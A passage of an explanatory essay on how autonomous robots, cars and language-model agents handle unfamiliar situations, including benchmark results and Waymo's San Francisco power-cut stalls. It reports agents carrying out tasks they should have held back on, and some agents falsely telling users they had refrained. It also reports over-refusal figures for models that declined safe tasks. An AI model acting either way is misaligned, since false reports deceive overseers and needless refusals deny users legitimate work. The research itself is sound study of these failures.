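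4. *Work with partial information.*
5. *Adapt to an open world*, by learning new strategies and changing old ones.
6. *Adapt at any speed*, reacting at once when necessary and thinking for longer when there is time.
7. *Persevere* with the task on the first encounter, without practice.
8. *Improve efficiently*, so that a few encounters are enough to do better.

They argue that no existing approach meets all eight.

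| Approach | Objection |
|---|---|
| Give the agent broad knowledge in advance | The knowledge may be incomplete or wrong for the new situation |
| Let it think for longer, replan or learn a new model | It may run out of time, and may still lack an adequate model |
| Give it a fixed fallback, such as a drone's return to base | It gives up the task and learns nothing, and the designers must have chosen the right trigger and response |
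| Steer it back to familiar states | There may be no way back, or the way back may lead away from the goal |
| Carry on as usual and adapt gradually | A catastrophe may come first |
| Identify the type of novelty and pick a matching response | The same type may call for speed on one occasion and careful planning on another |
| Replan up to a time limit, then use a fixed fallback | The preset limit may not suit the situation, and the agent doesn't improve |

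Wray and colleagues consider the last two the closest to a solution. The objections are fair, but some matter less than others. A drone that returns to base doesn't need to learn anything itself if its developers study the flight afterwards. Survival and perseverance also conflict, so a response that sacrifices the task may be the right one. The list also leaves out asking a person, which is what most robots and driverless cars do.

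One proposal borrows from appraisal theory, a psychological account of emotion in which people quickly judge how new, urgent and controllable a situation is, and whether it helps or hinders their goals. An agent could make similar judgments and use them to choose a method for making its decision. A hotel robot in a new situation would get out of the way at once if the situation was urgent, and otherwise could look around or ask.

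Wray and colleagues present no implementation, so their account of how this would meet all eight requirements is a hypothesis. The judgments would depend on the same sensors as the rest of the agent, so a robot that can't detect glass would rate the pavement ahead as familiar. Wray and colleagues also don't specify which judgments should lead to which strategy. They expect the agent to learn this, but it would need experience of strange situations to do so.

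### Getting back to familiar ground

Annie Chen and colleagues tested one of the approaches in the table in *You Only Live Once* (2022). Their simulated agents had experience of a task, then got one long attempt at a changed version without being returned to the start. For example, a running robot trained on a clear track met hurdles. The researchers trained a second model to distinguish the agent's current states from those in its earlier experience, giving more weight to earlier states that were closer to success. They rewarded the agent for reaching states that this model couldn't distinguish from those more successful earlier states.

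Agents that used this kind of guidance were 20% to 60% more successful than those that only continued learning, because they recovered faster from unfamiliar states. But in these simulations, an agent that got stuck could keep trying until it got free. The method is much less useful for a car stuck on a railway crossing, which may not have time to keep trying, and it can't help if the familiar state no longer exists.

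### Learning when to ask

Carnegie Mellon's CoBots followed their designers' rules for when to ask for help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), by Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato and colleagues, proposes a robot that learns when to ask. The robot has four levels of autonomy: a person can do the job, approve each action in advance, watch and step in if necessary, or leave the robot to act alone. For each kind of situation, the robot estimates how the person will respond at each level. It then chooses an action and a level together to keep the total penalty low, including a penalty for using the person's time.

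Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds to ask for approval to open a door, and a failed attempt without approval wastes ten minutes. The robot should ask if its chance of failure is above 5%, because 5% of ten minutes is 30 seconds. If it initially estimates a 20% chance, it asks. The estimate falls as approvals accumulate, and once it is below 5%, the robot opens that kind of door without asking.

Basich and colleagues proved that the robot settles on the best level for its actual ability under certain assumptions, including that the person responds consistently and the robot gets enough experience of each situation. They tested the system on simulated deliveries, with doors to open and roads to cross, and on simulated driving. As the system gained experience, it chose the right level more often and its costs fell.

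This works well for situations that recur, but an unforeseen situation has no record of approvals. If the robot's description of the world doesn't distinguish it from a familiar one, the robot will rely on approvals that were given for the familiar one. After a hundred approvals for light doors, it may push a heavy fire door without asking. A second paper from the same group, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), addresses part of this problem. If a person approves an action in some cases and refuses it in others that look identical to the robot, the robot searches for a feature that explains the difference, such as the door's weight, and adds it to its description. To do this, the robot needs a sensor that detects the feature, and a person must have refused the action at least once.

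### Do language-model agents know when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* tests whether language-model agents hold back when they should. In five of its eight scenarios, the agent could detect the problem before doing anything. The request may omit a necessary detail, such as which patient's record to send. It may be ambiguous, contradict itself, or call for something drastic without any sign that the user has considered the consequences. The available tools may also be unable to do the job. In the other three, the problem emerges during the task. An essential tool fails, two sources conflict, or the agent finds a new danger, such as files marked as critical in a folder it is supposed to empty.

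Each of the 263 tasks has a second version that differs in one detail and that the agent should carry out, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The newest of the 17 models tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back correctly on 59% of those they shouldn't have. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

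When an agent should have held back, it did the task anyway about 22% of the time, including nearly 3% in which it then told the user it had refrained. In another 18%, it took no harmful action but didn't explain why it had stopped, so the user had nothing to act on. Agents were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only produced a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account that held less than $5,000, and only the low balance prevented the transfer.

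The researchers measured wrongful refusals for three of the models, with and without a strict instruction to check each request and stop if anything was wrong.

| Model | Strict instruction? | Rightly held back | Wrongly held back | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 44.0% | 5.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 75.1% | 11.5% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 43.0% | 7.6% | 36.9% |
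| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 67.0% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 79.0% | 18.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 92.9% | 40.7% | 51.2% |

The instruction helped the two models that acted too readily but made the cautious one worse overall. It was written with the eight scenarios in mind, so an ordinary developer's instruction might help less.

In the three scenarios where the problem emerges during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign. *AgentAbstain* concludes that agents mostly notice the problem and carry on anyway. Some clearly do. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential, then reproduced the contents. But an agent can also receive a warning sign without noticing what it means. In another task, a location record showed a person on foot in two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes. Models from Anthropic,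 Google and OpenAI all had the record, and none questioned it.

### The case for informed abstention

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) blame the way developers train and test agents. People who rate models' answers tend to prefer confident ones, and most tests reward finishing the task. Some tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. The paper also mentions an exception, a well-known customer-service test on which an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38%, ahead of GPT-4o.

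In their alternative, informed abstention, the agent pauses, identifies what is missing and takes a specific next step. If it lacks a detail, it asks for it. If it can't confirm a claim, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if the check fails. If nobody has authorised a serious action, it states exactly what it plans to do and asks for approval.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put these rules in the agent's instructions and, separately, in a program that intercepts each tool call. They tested seven models on 144 scenarios about personnel records and computer infrastructure, 120 of them hazardous and 24 safe.

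With no rules, GPT-4o stopped 53% of the hazardous actions and completed 79% of the safe tasks. With written instructions, it stopped 83% of the hazardous actions but completed only 4% of the safe tasks, or one in 24. With the intercepting program, it stopped 90% and completed 92%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, completed only 29% of the safe tasks even without rules. The program raised this to 79% and stopped 90% of the hazardous actions. Written instructions don't always make an agent useless, since they improved both figures for GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models.

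The program works well partly because developers have listed the details each tool requires and decided which actions need approval. This is feasible for a payroll agent with a dozen tools, and it lets the program handle many unforeseen situations as missing details, which the developers did foresee. It doesn't help when a request is complete and authorised but wrong for a reason nobody listed.

### The San Francisco power cut

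All of these methods may end with a request to a person, which works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis froze during rides across the city, according to the Bloomberg report *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Videos showed several taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

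According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told city supervisors that the cars had coped early on, but requests overloaded the remote staff as the power cut continued into the evening.

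An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes of driving, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds. That makes eight requests a minute, enough to keep four operators busy, so a team of ten has plenty to spare. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The ten operators can answer only 20 requests a minute, so the queue grows until just 200 cars are driving, because 200 cars produce 20 requests a minute. The other 600 are waiting, and each waits

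*600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes*

for an answer that takes 30 seconds.

Keeping all the cars moving would take at least 40 operators, 30 of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Alternatively, if each car cut its requests to one every 50 minutes, there would be at most 16 requests a minute, which the original ten operators could handle.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the time of a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo could tell the whole fleet about a power cut, and the cars then didn't need to ask remote staff. But a mistake in that message would affect every car, whereas an operator who looks at one junction at a time can make exceptions.

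### When stopping is not acceptable

A car that waits half a minute at a dark junction does little harm, but one that waits half an hour may block an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's submission to the state regulator, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car held it up. Firefighters sent to the substation where the power cut began had to spend time moving another Waymo car, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a building fire.

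Like the cars, the emergency services could not get enough help. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls without getting an effective response.

The total effect is uncertain. Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. Waymo points out that some stops were due to ordinary traffic, so not every stop was a car waiting for help. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents, possibly over a longer period.

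Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m., but this did not immediately clear the streets, and the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars still had to park or return to their depots, and some were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that operators may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

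Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of "operational management" and not of the cars' software. That is mostly right, since asking for confirmation was a reasonable policy for one car. But the software could also account for the length of the queue. If an answer is likely to take 20 minutes, the car could pull over before the junction instead of stopping in it. This would need care, because Cruise's taxi did its worst damage while pulling over after a crash.

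Even with information about a power cut, a car at a dark junction also has to detect whether anyone is directing traffic. Police officers did so at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may not follow their signals. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis' software in November 2026 over problems with manually controlled junctions and closed motorway lanes. The update for power cuts didn't help with flooding that same month, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. They caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.
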